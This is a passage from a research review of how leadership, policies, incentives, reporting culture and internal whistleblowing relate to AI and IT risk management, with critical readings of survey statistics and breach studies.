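Deng and colleagues found four main arguments that employees use, or think they could use, to persuade their teams and leaders. The first is that the work need not take much effort, for example if a test fits into the tools engineers already use. The second is that it benefits the company in the long run by protecting its reputation and its customers' trust. The third is that customers are asking for it. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once colleagues saw that customers wanted it. The fourth is the threat of regulation. This argument works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments, and even a law that has not yet come into force can lead a company to write policies and hire staff.

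Whether employees can persuade colleagues to address a risk depends a lot on how they present it. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the American investigative news organisation. Others argued that it was much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after, and one sent screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to influential colleagues. A participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

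Employees sometimes object to a project without giving their real reason. A researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues worried that a project to identify people in pictures using face recognition could lead to surveillance and bias. The researcher told management that the team was too small for the project and proposed software that would only check whether two pictures showed the same person. Management agreed, but the argument gave the company no reason to avoid the original project if it later hired more people.

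More generally, business arguments stop working when safety really does cost money. The head of risk at the medicines company could argue that a poisoned child would cost the company more than two weeks of lost sales, but an executive who thought nobody would trace the poisoning to the app could accept this argument and launch anyway. Many practitioners in the reviewed studies thought appeals to profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change, and some companies had adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

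Ali and colleagues' participants agreed that regulation would make leaders take the work more seriously, especially if it carried fines. Some worried about rules that would suit one kind of product but harm another, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data about its users. None of these studies compared the arguments under controlled conditions, so most of the evidence on which arguments work comes from the people who made them.

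### How fear kept bad news from Nokia's leaders

Ethics staff know that their job involves bringing bad news, but at Nokia, the Finnish company that dominated the mobile phone market before Apple's iPhone, ordinary managers had to do it too. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) studied the company's rapid decline between 2005 and 2010 through 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

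Top managers at Nokia feared competitors and shareholders, and they pressed middle managers to deliver faster without telling them how serious the outside threat was. Middle managers were more afraid of people inside the company, including their superiors, so they passed on less bad news. As a result, top managers thought Nokia's technology was better than it was and neglected long-term investment. Huy (2016), in *Leaders who can read collective emotions are more effective*, writes that middle managers feared losing status and resources more than they feared the competition.

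This fits Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence, in which employees keep quiet because of how managers respond to criticism. But at Nokia, top managers were also frightened and held information back. A rule protecting people who report problems would have dealt with only half of this, because middle managers would still not have known how much depended on an honest answer.

The fear at Nokia was not permanent. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, studied the company's move from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013. They found that other groups in the organisation helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions to the options, and that this made the radical change possible.

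The Nokia research has limits as evidence about risk management. It covers one company, and the bad news concerned a product that was falling behind, not one that might injure people. The people interviewed already knew that Nokia had lost, which makes it easy to remember fear as the cause. Apple might have won even if Nokia's managers had been unafraid. But the fear of reporting bad news does not depend on what the news is about. An engineer at the medicines company who expects to lose staff or standing over a failed test has the same reason to report it late, or to describe it as nearly solved.

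### How much weight the interviews can bear

Bengio and colleagues write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management, citing only the study by Rakova and colleagues. That study is limited support for such a broad claim because it is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people, partly recruited through one another, 21 of whom were in the United States. The interviews are good evidence that these factors hindered risk management at some companies, because participants could describe how. They are not evidence of how common the problem was or how large its effect, and the researchers did not compare companies with different leadership structures to see which managed risk better.

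Other research supports the claim. Ali and colleagues heard about the same conflicts over metrics and incentives in a different set of interviews, and the review by Deng and colleagues contains many more examples, so it is unlikely that Rakova and colleagues found an unusual group of frustrated employees. But many of the studies rely on the accounts of people whose job is to argue for more caution. Such people might feel short of time, staff and influence even in a company that was about as cautious as it should be, and more studies of the same kind would not resolve this problem.

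Interviews are best at explaining how something happens. For example, a count of ethics reviews could show that they tend to happen late, but a researcher would have to talk to the team to learn that it had put off the review because it was worried about its launch date. Interviews are much worse at showing what would have happened otherwise. In the hospital case, an engineer's refusal made management reconsider, but nobody knows whether the update would have hurt a patient. None of the four interview studies described here measured whether harm fell, so they offer no evidence at the fourth level of success.

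People also describe their own work imperfectly. Widder and colleagues warn that participants may remember events in light of what happened later, or give answers that make them look good. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), which draws on interviews with 40 developers, describes significant gaps between how they saw themselves and what their work was like. Developers often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made, so interviewers who ask about such decisions will hear only about the ones developers noticed.

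Many of the people who declined interviews with Ali and colleagues cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Their absence could distort the results in either direction, since the people under the tightest restrictions may have had the worst experiences, or may have worked for companies with cautious lawyers. Researchers have also studied engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists more than executives, lawyers and compliance officers, although executives are the people whose commitment is in question.

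Most participants in these studies come from the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. Deng and colleagues report the share of studies with American participants inconsistently, as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. This imbalance matters because attitudes seem to differ between countries. In one study comparing American and Chinese technology workers, the Americans worried that big data would deepen racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese workers were more optimistic and hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions.

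The research covers frontier AI developers least. Most of the reviewed papers concern older kinds of machine learning, such as predictive models, rather than the generative models these companies build. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study how this work is done at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they suspect the speed and high stakes create different problems. An employee who tests a frontier model for dangerous capabilities might have far more influence than a volunteer who checked an algorithm for bias in 2019, but might also face stricter secrecy and much greater pressure to launch.

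## What surveys find about leadership, policies and incentives

Researchers have to ask hundreds of people the same questions to find out how common rushed or missing reviews are, and whether they are rarer under committed leaders. Genevieve Smith of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues did this for generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), with funding from Google. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, most of whom also lived there.

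The researchers chose product managers because others had described them as gatekeepers. In the medicines launch, the product manager helps decide whether dose testing lasts a week or an afternoon.

### What people in product roles say they do

About 80% of the respondents reported at least one of eight responsible AI practices. The table's figures for all respondents come from Smith and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from the regression coefficients in *Gen AI Report 2*, a page of working output from the same survey, and are not adjusted for company size or industry. People who did not know whether their company had a policy or committed leadership are counted as "without".

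| Practice | All | Without leadership commitment | With it | Without an AI policy | With one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 46.9% | 40% | 56% | 38% | 61% |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% | 29% | 62% | 27% | 68% |
| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38.3% | 29% | 51% | 31% | 51% |
| Documenting data or models | 30.7% | 20% | 46% | 22% | 46% |
| Using methods that explain a model's output | 30.4% | 23% | 41% | 24% | 41% |
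| Testing for bias | 30.0% | 22% | 41% | 23% | 42% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% | 15% | 40% | 19% | 36% |
| Adversarial testing | 14.2% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 29% |

Practices that take few resources are mostly more common than those that take many. One person can protect customers' privacy by reading a model's terms of service, but adversarial testing takes specialists, tools and usually a senior manager's approval. BCG, a consultancy, found a similar pattern in a 2025 survey of 1,221 respondents from 70 countries. Many organisations were quickly building up policies and training, but testing and evaluation were often underdeveloped or missing. Smith and colleagues also cite a study of 1,000 organisations in which 9% had fully developed responsible AI arrangements at the organisational level, but only 0.8% had mature ones in their operations.

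When asked what made responsible use difficult, 77% of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like, 46% said they lacked resources or tools, 39% lacked training and 37% lacked incentives. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, said that many people "don't know what to test" and described promotions as closely tied to shipping products. Only 19% of respondents said their company had clear incentives for responsible use. These findings are consistent with interviews in which ethics staff say their work has low priority and limited resources, although few of these respondents specialise in ethics.

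Some product managers assumed that another team had dealt with the problem. Peter, another interviewee, trusted that colleagues had approved a tool because so many teams had to sign off before anything reached the market. In earlier studies, engineers and designers thought product managers made the ethical decisions, while the product managers in this one looked to senior management. One interviewee's company addressed part of this by having staff enter every dataset and its licence terms in a shared tool. The approval number went into the product's record, where compliance staff could look it up.

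### Why an odds ratio of 14 does not mean fourteen times as likely

Smith and colleagues then tested whether each practice was more common where respondents reported four conditions: leadership commitment, responsible AI principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how a yes-or-no outcome varies with other factors, and controlled for company size and industry. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

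Leadership commitment, principles and policies each had a statistically significant link with all eight practices. The odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment, from 1.83 (data privacy) to 7.06 (training) for principles, and from 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (adversarial testing) for policies. Incentives had a significant link with six of the practices, but not with protecting data privacy or documenting data and models.

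Smith and colleagues write that a policy increases the "likelihood" of adversarial testing 14.44 times, but the figure refers to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Multiplying the odds by 14.44 does not multiply the probability by the same amount, so the result does not mean that fourteen times as many people do adversarial testing, although most readers will take it that way.

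Suppose 3% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.447, which is a probability of 0.447 ÷ 1.447, or about 31%. That is about ten times the original 3%.

The difference is much larger for a common practice. If 30% of people at companies without principles take training, their odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 7.06 gives odds of 3.03 at companies with principles, or a probability of about 75%. That is two and a half times 30%; seven times 30% would be 210%, which is impossible.

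The same confusion between odds and likelihood appears in an article for business readers. In *The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use*, written for the World Economic Forum, Smith (2025) says product managers whose companies have AI principles and supportive leaders are "nearly 3 times more likely" to work alongside colleagues who specialise in responsible AI or safety. *Gen AI Survey Report*, based on the same survey, gives the figures for leadership commitment. About 54% of respondents who reported that commitment worked with such colleagues, against 29% of those who did not. The odds ratio is 2.89, but the practice is only 1.9 times as common. For bias testing, the odds ratio is 2.38 and the practice is 1.8 times as common.

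The figure of 14.44 is also less precise than it looks, because only 43 people in the survey did adversarial testing. The coefficients in *Gen AI Report 2* imply that 33 of the 114 people with a policy did it, as did 10 of the 189 without one. The practice was therefore about 5.5 times as common among people with a policy, with an unadjusted odds ratio of 7.3 (95% confidence interval roughly 3.4 to 15.5). The estimate doubled once the researchers controlled for company size and industry. With so few cases across so many industries, a few different answers could have changed it substantially. It would be safer to say that adversarial testing was several times as common where there was a policy.

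### Whether the conditions cause the practices

Even a precise odds ratio would not show that writing a policy leads people to test more, because the same person reports both the conditions and the practices in one questionnaire. Someone who took a training course may have learned there that the company had AI principles, while a colleague who skipped it may not know they exist. The survey would then link principles with training even if nobody took the course because of the principles. People also differ in how readily they tick boxes, and some may claim practices because they sound responsible, either of which could strengthen the apparent link.

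The four conditions also tend to occur together. Respondents ticked 427 boxes for them, by the counts implied in *Gen AI Report 2*, and 71 people said their company had none. Those who ticked any therefore averaged nearly two. Smith and colleagues describe the conditions as a set of predictors, but their ratios are close to those in *Gen AI Report 2*, which tests each condition alone. For principles and training, the ratio is 6.5 in the report and 7.06 in the paper. This suggests that the paper also tested each condition alone. Holding the other three constant would probably have produced lower ratios. The published ratios seem to describe companies that do several of these things at once, so a company that copied only the policy might see much less change.

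Another problem is that the researchers surveyed people only once, so it is unclear whether the policies or the practices came first. A policy may lead engineers to do adversarial testing, or a company whose engineers already do it may later write it into a policy. Large legal risks could also lead a company to adopt both the policy and the testing.

Respondents reported leadership commitment by ticking "Leadership that has expressed commitment to responsible AI". This measures what leaders say, not whether they pay for testers or delay launches, so the result is only indirect evidence about executive commitment. In the table, 80% of respondents whose leaders had expressed commitment still did no adversarial testing and 59% did not test for bias, which suggests that leaders often express commitment without ensuring that these tests are done.

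The questions about practices concerned "using gen AI tools", which could mean building a model into a product or asking a chatbot to summarise a meeting. The "policy" might be a full testing standard or a rule against pasting customers' names into ChatGPT. Only 19.8% of respondents worked in IT, with 15.8% in manufacturing and 12.2% in retail, although Smith and colleagues describe them as clustered in technology and related industries. About 30% worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. Most respondents were not describing a large technology firm, let alone a frontier AI developer.

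The survey doesn't establish a clear division between practices that need incentives and practices that don't. Smith and colleagues argue that individuals can do low-effort things like protecting privacy without incentives, while collective work that takes more effort depends on them. This is plausible, but the lack of a significant link between incentives and protecting privacy doesn't show that there is no link. Only 59 people reported clear incentives. Of these, 56% protected data privacy, against 45% of the others, and with a sample this small, that difference could be due to chance. Asking about a model's data, which the researchers also class as low-effort and individual, did have a significant link with incentives.

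The survey does show that policies and practices often occur together, at least in people's own accounts. People whose companies had a policy reported more of all eight practices than people whose companies had none. If most policies were purely symbolic, as the most pessimistic version of decoupling theory suggests, the two groups would have reported about as much testing as each other. Formal support was not always essential, though, as 59% of the 71 people whose companies had none of the four conditions reported at least one practice.

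A broader sample would not remove these doubts. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) covers 414 people in 43 countries, recruited through Prolific and sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, but it too relies on participants' accounts of what they know and do. Using a different source for each side of the link would help more. At the medicines company, a researcher could ask the head of risk whether a testing policy exists, count the dose tests in the engineers' logs, and repeat both checks a year after the policy changed.

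### Reports that make a project look healthier than it is

Leaders cannot act on test results that never reach them. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, people who said expectations about responsibility were unclear felt more discomfort about raising problems, averaging 3.23 on a five-point scale against 2.85 for everyone else, a fairly small difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They also worried slightly more about being called a troublemaker, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Gen AI Survey Report* found that people whose leaders had expressed commitment felt more comfortable making suggestions to their supervisor, at 4.07 against 3.45.

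Information systems researchers have studied a more specific version of this problem, which they call selective status reporting, where a project manager gives executives a misleading account of how a project is going. The manager can do this without lying, by leaving out a bad test result.

Iacovou, Jeff Smith and Thompson (2005) ran two surveys for *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, one of people who send status reports and one of people who receive them. Both groups associated better reporting with better results on the task and for the people involved. The recipients also linked it to better outcomes for the organisation. Surveying both groups strengthens the finding, which does not rest only on managers who think well of their own reports. But each person still judged both the reporting and the outcome, so an executive whose project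 ended badly may remember the reports as worse than they were.

In 2009 the same three researchers published a larger survey, of 561 project managers. It again linked the quality of reporting to project performance, and it found that the harmful kind of selective reporting was optimistic bias, which makes a project look better than it is. The likely explanation is that executives who receive overly optimistic reports miss the chance to step in. But managers of failing projects also have more to hide, so poor performance may cause some of the bias.

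In a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on IT systems for government agencies, people were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large, important or had too few controls. Bias therefore seems to be worst on the projects where accurate reports matter most, which gives an executive some reason to check unusually good news about the company's biggest launch.

Adding controls can backfire. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes projects in which teams thought an auditor's scrutiny was unfair and added nothing, so they began to report defensively. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive still. In the survey of government projects, however, bias was more common without controls, so the effect of a control seems to depend partly on whether the people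 under review consider it fair and useful. If the head of risk at the medicines company responds to bad test results by helping to fix the assistant, engineers have more reason to report the next ones promptly.

These findings are consistent with Smith and colleagues' view that how staff and their superiors interact matters. They come from ordinary IT projects, where nobody needed an ethical motive to speak up. They are less informative about harm, because a project can perform well by meeting its budget and deadline while its product injures people.

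### Policy, culture and software that breaks

Surveys that ask about failures in finished software measure something closer to harm. The largest programme of this kind is DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which grew out of research on software teams in 2013 and joined Google Cloud in 2018. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) combines more than 100 hours of qualitative data with survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected in June and July 2025.

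DORA measures software delivery in two ways. Throughput covers how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. Instability covers the share of releases that need immediate repair, known as the change fail rate, and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. If the medicines company releases 50 updates to its assistant and has to fix or withdraw four of them immediately, its change fail rate is 8%. This rate is a much closer measure of harm to patients than the number of training certificates, although it doesn't count injuries.

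Gene Kim, one of the original researchers, recalls in the report's foreword that the 2013 work challenged a common belief about caution by showing that companies still caused chaos when they released software only once a year, after elaborate planning and approvals. Reliability seemed to require smaller, more frequent releases, with automated tests and a culture of learning. On this view, the medicines company would protect patients better by releasing small changes and quickly catching the bad ones than by relying on its approval process. This approach works best when mistakes are reversible. Even if the company withdraws a bad update within an hour, a child may already have taken the wrong dose.

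The 2025 results complicate the idea that speed and reliability go together, because people who used more AI reported both higher throughput and more instability. DORA's explanation is that teams have adapted to work faster, but the systems that should catch their errors have not kept up. The effects are modest. DORA's chart of estimates for ten outcomes ends at 0.2 standard deviations, a shift that would move an average respondent from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement".

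DORA also says that AI amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. It lists seven capabilities that strengthen AI's benefits, including a clear AI policy, good internal data and a focus on users. Kim's examples are consistent with this. At Adidas, teams that could test and release their work independently gained 20–30% in productivity from AI, while teams whose work was tightly tied to a central business system gained little or nothing. At Booking.com, use of AI coding tools was uneven until developers received training. But both examples are about output, and a team that writes more code can also ship more faults.

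DORA associates a clear AI policy with better organisational performance, while Smith and colleagues associate one with better practices, as reported by staff. Neither finding shows that a policy reduces harm to customers. DORA calls its seven capabilities "proven" to amplify AI's benefits, which is too strong for a survey carried out at one time. Google also has an interest in both projects, since it runs DORA, funded the study by Smith and colleagues, and sells AI tools to software teams. However, DORA also reports that AI use is associated with less stable software, a finding that does not favour those tools.

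DORA's changing results are a reason for caution about any single survey. In its 2024 survey, greater use of AI was associated with lower throughput and lower stability, but a year later it was associated with higher throughput. AI tools and the people using them may have improved in the meantime, but DORA had also changed how it measured the outcomes, so we cannot tell from the two surveys how much of the reversal was real.

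## What statistical studies of breaches, internal reports and project results find

Some researchers avoid the weaknesses of self-reports by measuring outcomes with public records of data breaches, lawsuits and fines. A breach exposes people's information, so these studies come closer than staff surveys to measuring the fourth level of success, a fall in harm. But serious incidents are rare, and researchers can count only the ones that somebody discovered and made public.

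### Executives who know about technology

*The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang, 2013) used breaches from 2003 to 2008 to test whether companies that give their head of IT more money and authority lose less data. Companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to have a breach. Breaches were also less likely where that executive had a higher salary, and where the bonuses and shares of IT executives differed more from those of other executives. Seniority and salary are better evidence of executive commitment than a survey response saying that leaders have expressed it, because the company has to give something up to provide them.

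*Information Risk Management and IT Executives’ Structural Status*, a 2010 poster by Kwon, Rees and Wang on an early version of this research, used 232 breaches at public companies and estimated a breach odds ratio of about 0.69 for companies with an IT executive in the top team. If 16% of companies without one had a breach, about 12% of companies with one would. The estimate was preliminary, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 1.06, so it is compatible with a large benefit and with none.

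A company that includes its head of IT in top management probably takes technology seriously in other ways, such as spending more on security, and that spending may be what prevents breaches. The poster links higher turnover among IT executives with more breaches and suggests that turnover disrupts a company's security strategy. But breaches may also cause turnover, since companies replace executives because of them.

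*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, published in *Information Systems Research*, covers 2005 to 2017. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had IT expertise reported fewer breaches, and so did companies with a chief information officer in the top management team. The results held in a matched sample of similar companies.

An earlier study, *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017), found the opposite for chief executives. It examined companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, between 2005 and 2013. Executives counted as experts if they had a degree in a subject such as computer science or had previously held an IT job. The data covered 9,633 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year), of which 127 included a reported breach.

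| Condition | Share of firm-years with a reported breach | Share of other firm-years | Odds ratio, adjusted for size, industry and other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with IT expertise | 9.4% (12 of 127) | 7.0% | 1.8 |
| Technology committee on the board | 3.9% (5 of 127) | 2.4% | 2.9 |
| Chief financial officer with IT expertise | 3.1% (4 of 127) | 5.8% | 0.44 |

Haislip and colleagues concluded that expert chief executives and technology committees help companies to detect and report breaches, while expert chief financial officers help to prevent them. They had predicted this pattern, reasoning that chief executives set strategy and monitor the company while finance chiefs are closer to its daily controls. But the study measures only reported breaches, and its data cannot distinguish a breach that an alert chief executive uncovered from one that a careless chief executive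 allowed. The researchers acknowledge that companies with expert chief executives or technology committees may simply suffer more breaches.

The odds ratios are also based on very small numbers. If finance chiefs' expertise made no difference, about seven of the 127 breaches would have happened under an expert finance chief, and four did. Haislip and colleagues also note that companies with both a technology committee and an expert chief executive or finance chief had no reported breaches. But the sample included only about 40 firm-years from such companies, and at the sample's average breach rate, the chance of no breach in 40 firm-years is better than even.

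The studies disagree even about heads of IT. In the data from 2005 to 2013, companies with a chief information officer were about as likely to report a breach as companies without one (odds ratio 0.97). Differences in company size could explain some of these disagreements. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (2026) points out that large firms have more security resources but also more bureaucracy and resistance to change, so the same expertise may achieve more in one company than in another.

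### When a safer company reports more incidents

Suppose the medicines company has ten data leaks a year and notices three of them. It then hires better security staff, who cut the leaks to five and notice four. The public record shows a rise from three leaks to four, although the company has halved the real number. Reported incidents equal actual incidents multiplied by the share that somebody finds and discloses. Good risk management should reduce the number of incidents and increase that share, so the reported figure could rise or fall.

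This detection problem makes theories about executives hard to refute. If researchers treat fewer reported breaches as evidence of better prevention and more as evidence of better detection, any result can look like a success for the executive. Predicting the direction beforehand, as Haislip and colleagues did, helps a little. A separate measure of detection, such as how long each company took to notice a breach, would help more.

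Publicity can distort the count too. Hsu and Wang (2021), in *Too Busy to Monitor?*, found more reported security incidents at companies whose directors also sat on other companies' boards. The link was stronger for independent directors, who come from outside the company. Hsu and Wang suggest that busy directors have less time to learn about a company's security and question its managers. However, they measured directors' connections rather than their time, scoring a company higher if its directors linked it to other well-connected companies. They also counted only incidents that appeared in the news. Well-connected companies may be better known, so journalists may be more likely to report their breaches. Hsu and Wang adjusted for the number of employees, but that does not fully account for how well known a company is.

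### Security tools that hospitals own and may not use

Decoupling theory predicts that a company may buy a safeguard and never make it part of daily work. The medicines company, for instance, could install a filter that checks doses and leave it switched off in half its products. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) looked for this pattern in more than 5,000 American hospitals, which had 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. The study counted the security technologies each hospital had in service, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners.

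The researchers had no direct measure of how well staff used these tools, so they fitted a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. They called one group symbolic adopters, meaning hospitals that adopt technology mainly to look responsible, and the other substantive adopters, meaning those that build it into their routines. To justify the labels, they used organisation theory to predict which hospitals would be symbolic. Small, old, for-profit and religious hospitals were more likely to fall into that group, as predicted, as were those in small health systems and those slow to adopt new technology. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic, but these mostly fell into the substantive group.

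Across all hospitals, having more security tools was not associated with fewer breaches. In 2005, each additional tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a reported breach. The odds then rose by about a further 6% per tool each year among symbolic adopters and about 2% among substantive adopters, though the 2% rise could be due to chance. By 2013, the modelled probability of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for an average symbolic adopter than for an average substantive one, compared with a gap of 0.3 points in 2005.

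Angst and colleagues conclude that security tools work better when hospitals integrate them deeply, which is plausible but which their method cannot establish. The model used the hospitals' breaches to form the groups, so it is unsurprising that one group's breaches rose faster. Hospitals in that group may have used their tools badly, attracted more attackers, had worse luck or disclosed more of their breaches. Hospital characteristics give the group labels some independent but imprecise support. For-profit hospitals had about 83 times the odds of being in the symbolic group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to more than 1,000.

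The 38-point gap is also hard to reconcile with the number of breaches, since only 2.1% of hospitals had one in 2013. If symbolic adopters had a breach rate of at least 38%, they could make up no more than about 5% of hospitals. Either the model greatly overstates their risk, or far fewer hospitals adopted technology for show than the most pessimistic version of decoupling theory suggests.

The link between tools and breaches may also arise because the tools reveal breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. One of the tools was an intrusion detection system, which is designed to do this. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered, but they suggest instead that publicity about advanced security attracts hackers. To check whether hospitals were buying tools in response to breaches, they compared tools in one year with breaches in later years, and the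 reverse. Their results barely changed, but this check cannot show whether the tools caused breaches or revealed them.

The number of breached hospitals depends on how a study counts those in health systems, which are groups of hospitals under common ownership. When a system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted every hospital in it as breached, because most hospitals shared an electronic index of patients with the rest of their system. This gave 515 hospitals with a breach from 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study using the same databases found 234. The yearly totals rise from nine hospitals in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fall to 37 in 2007. Hospital security can hardly have worsened and recovered that quickly. A few breaches at large systems could explain the jump, or changes in reporting could, since the main source of breach data had started its list only in 2005.

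A stronger test would measure consistency before looking at the breaches. Researchers could check each hospital's logs to see whether staff in every department used the encryption the hospital had paid for, and then follow reported breaches over the next few years.

### Companies whose employees use the hotline

Lawsuits and fines are a useful outcome for studying internal transparency because outsiders bring them, so they depend less on a company's own ability to find problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports submitted through the internal reporting systems of more than 1,000 public companies in the United States. Companies that received more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts involved were lower.

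The data came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems to more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The reports covered accounting problems, harassment, business integrity, workplace safety and theft. Stubben and Welch looked at how many reports each system received, how much information they contained and how often managers reviewed them. All the companies already had a system, so the study compares heavily used systems with lightly used ones and cannot show what happens when a company sets one up.

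Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies, in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth.

| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
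|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total paid in settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

These differences are modest. A company that would otherwise have had 100 pending lawsuits would have about 96 the next year. The larger drop in settlements may mean that managers who hear about a problem early can stop it from becoming expensive.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal hotline reports faced fewer lawsuits. If the number of reports varied mainly because some companies were in more trouble than others, those with more reports should have faced more lawsuits. The result is good evidence against treating a low number of reports as a sign of health. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that heavier use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators, which should matter to executives who worry that a hotline will encourage people to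 complain outside the company.

Good management may produce both the reports and the fewer lawsuits, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Companies that used their internal reporting systems more tended to be more profitable, while companies with weaker governance, or with more signs of managers manipulating earnings, used theirs less. A company with honest managers might receive many reports because its employees expect a fair hearing, and face few lawsuits because it treats people well. In that case, telling employees at a badly run company to report more would not bring the same benefit. Stubben and Welch write that more reports indicate "an effort by management to get ahead of problems", which is a stronger conclusion than the association supports.

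Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. An early report gives a company's lawyers time to collect evidence and settle a dispute quietly, so the company might pay less without having harmed fewer people. The findings may not carry over fully to AI developers' channels for reporting safety concerns, because a complaint about harassment differs from a warning that a product is dangerous.

The study does suggest that if the medicines company's hotline receives two reports a year from 3,000 employees, the board should find out whether people know about it and what happened to the last person who used it. The number may be low because employees have the same fears that Milliken and colleagues heard about from people who had stayed silent.

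### Whether formal risk management improves projects

Studies of breaches and hotlines each examine one part of risk management, but researchers who study IT projects have asked whether the standard sequence of risk management steps improves results at all. In *Does risk management contribute to IT project success?*, De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann (2010) meta-analysed the evidence for and against. They found that researchers had learned a great deal over the previous ten years about why IT projects fail, but they found very little evidence that anyone used this knowledge to manage risks in actual projects.

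De Bakker (2009), in *Risk management does (not) contribute to project success*, explains why the evidence was inconclusive. Many researchers studied finished projects to list what had gone wrong, and assumed that managers of later projects would act on the lists. Others studied risk management as a series of steps during a project, but often described how it should work instead of how people did it. Some of their studies reported benefits, including better estimates of the resources tasks needed and more timely delivery, but de Bakker considered the overall evidence anecdotal.

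The standard sequence rests on assumptions that are often false. In studies that de Bakker cites, project managers denied, ignored or put off responding to risks, and other people deliberately exaggerated a project's benefits and played down its dangers. Teams also skipped steps or did them in a different order. So a weak link between risk management and success has at least two explanations. The method may not work, or the projects in the sample may not have used it properly. A study that records only whether a project "had risk management" cannot distinguish between these explanations, just as a count of security tools cannot show whether a hospital's staff used them.

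Researchers also disagree about what success is. De Bakker interviewed four people involved in a project to install business management software at a large food company. The project finished on time and close to its budget, and production returned to its original level a week after the launch. All four called it a success. Yet the team had dropped some functions, and in one case staff had to replace an electronic data system with a fax machine. "We have regressed 10 years," users said. Researchers who measured only time and budget would have missed these problems.

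The same project suggested that risk management might work in a way the standard model leaves out. Interviewees said that discussing risks gave them a shared view of where the project stood and that naming an owner for each risk pushed people to act. De Bakker, Boonstra and Wortmann (2012), in *Risk managements' communicative effects influencing IT project success*, explored this idea in seven projects that installed similar software. Participants described direct effects, such as an action that reduced a risk, and what the researchers call communicative effects, which come from people talking about risks together. They considered risk identification the most influential activity.

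De Bakker, in *Dialogue on risk effects of project risk management on project success*, divides these communicative effects into effects on people's actions, perceptions, expectations and relationships. In the medicines launch, the pharmacist might mention at the first risk meeting that parents often ask about doses by weight. The engineers could change the assistant that afternoon, before anyone had entered the risk in the register. They would also know whom to ask the next time they were unsure about a dose. Replacing the meeting with an online form would lose much of this benefit, even if the register were kept.

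This fits the finding by Bryce and colleagues that risk registers depend on trust and personal contacts. But the seven projects are weaker evidence than a record of breaches, because the people who took part in the risk work also judged whether it had helped. They might remember a lively meeting more easily than a calculation that prevented a delay without anyone noticing. At the food company, only the project's managers and the chairs of its working groups took part in the risk work. The users' representative, who was not involved, was the only interviewee who did not say it had influenced the result. De Bakker and colleagues later tested risk identification in an experiment with 53 project groups, which avoids some of these problems.

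### How much data a clear answer would need

Suppose that 4% of firms have a serious incident in a typical year and that better risk governance would cut this to 2%. Halving serious incidents would be a remarkable achievement, but a study could easily miss it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for comparing two proportions, which gives the number of firm-years needed in each group:

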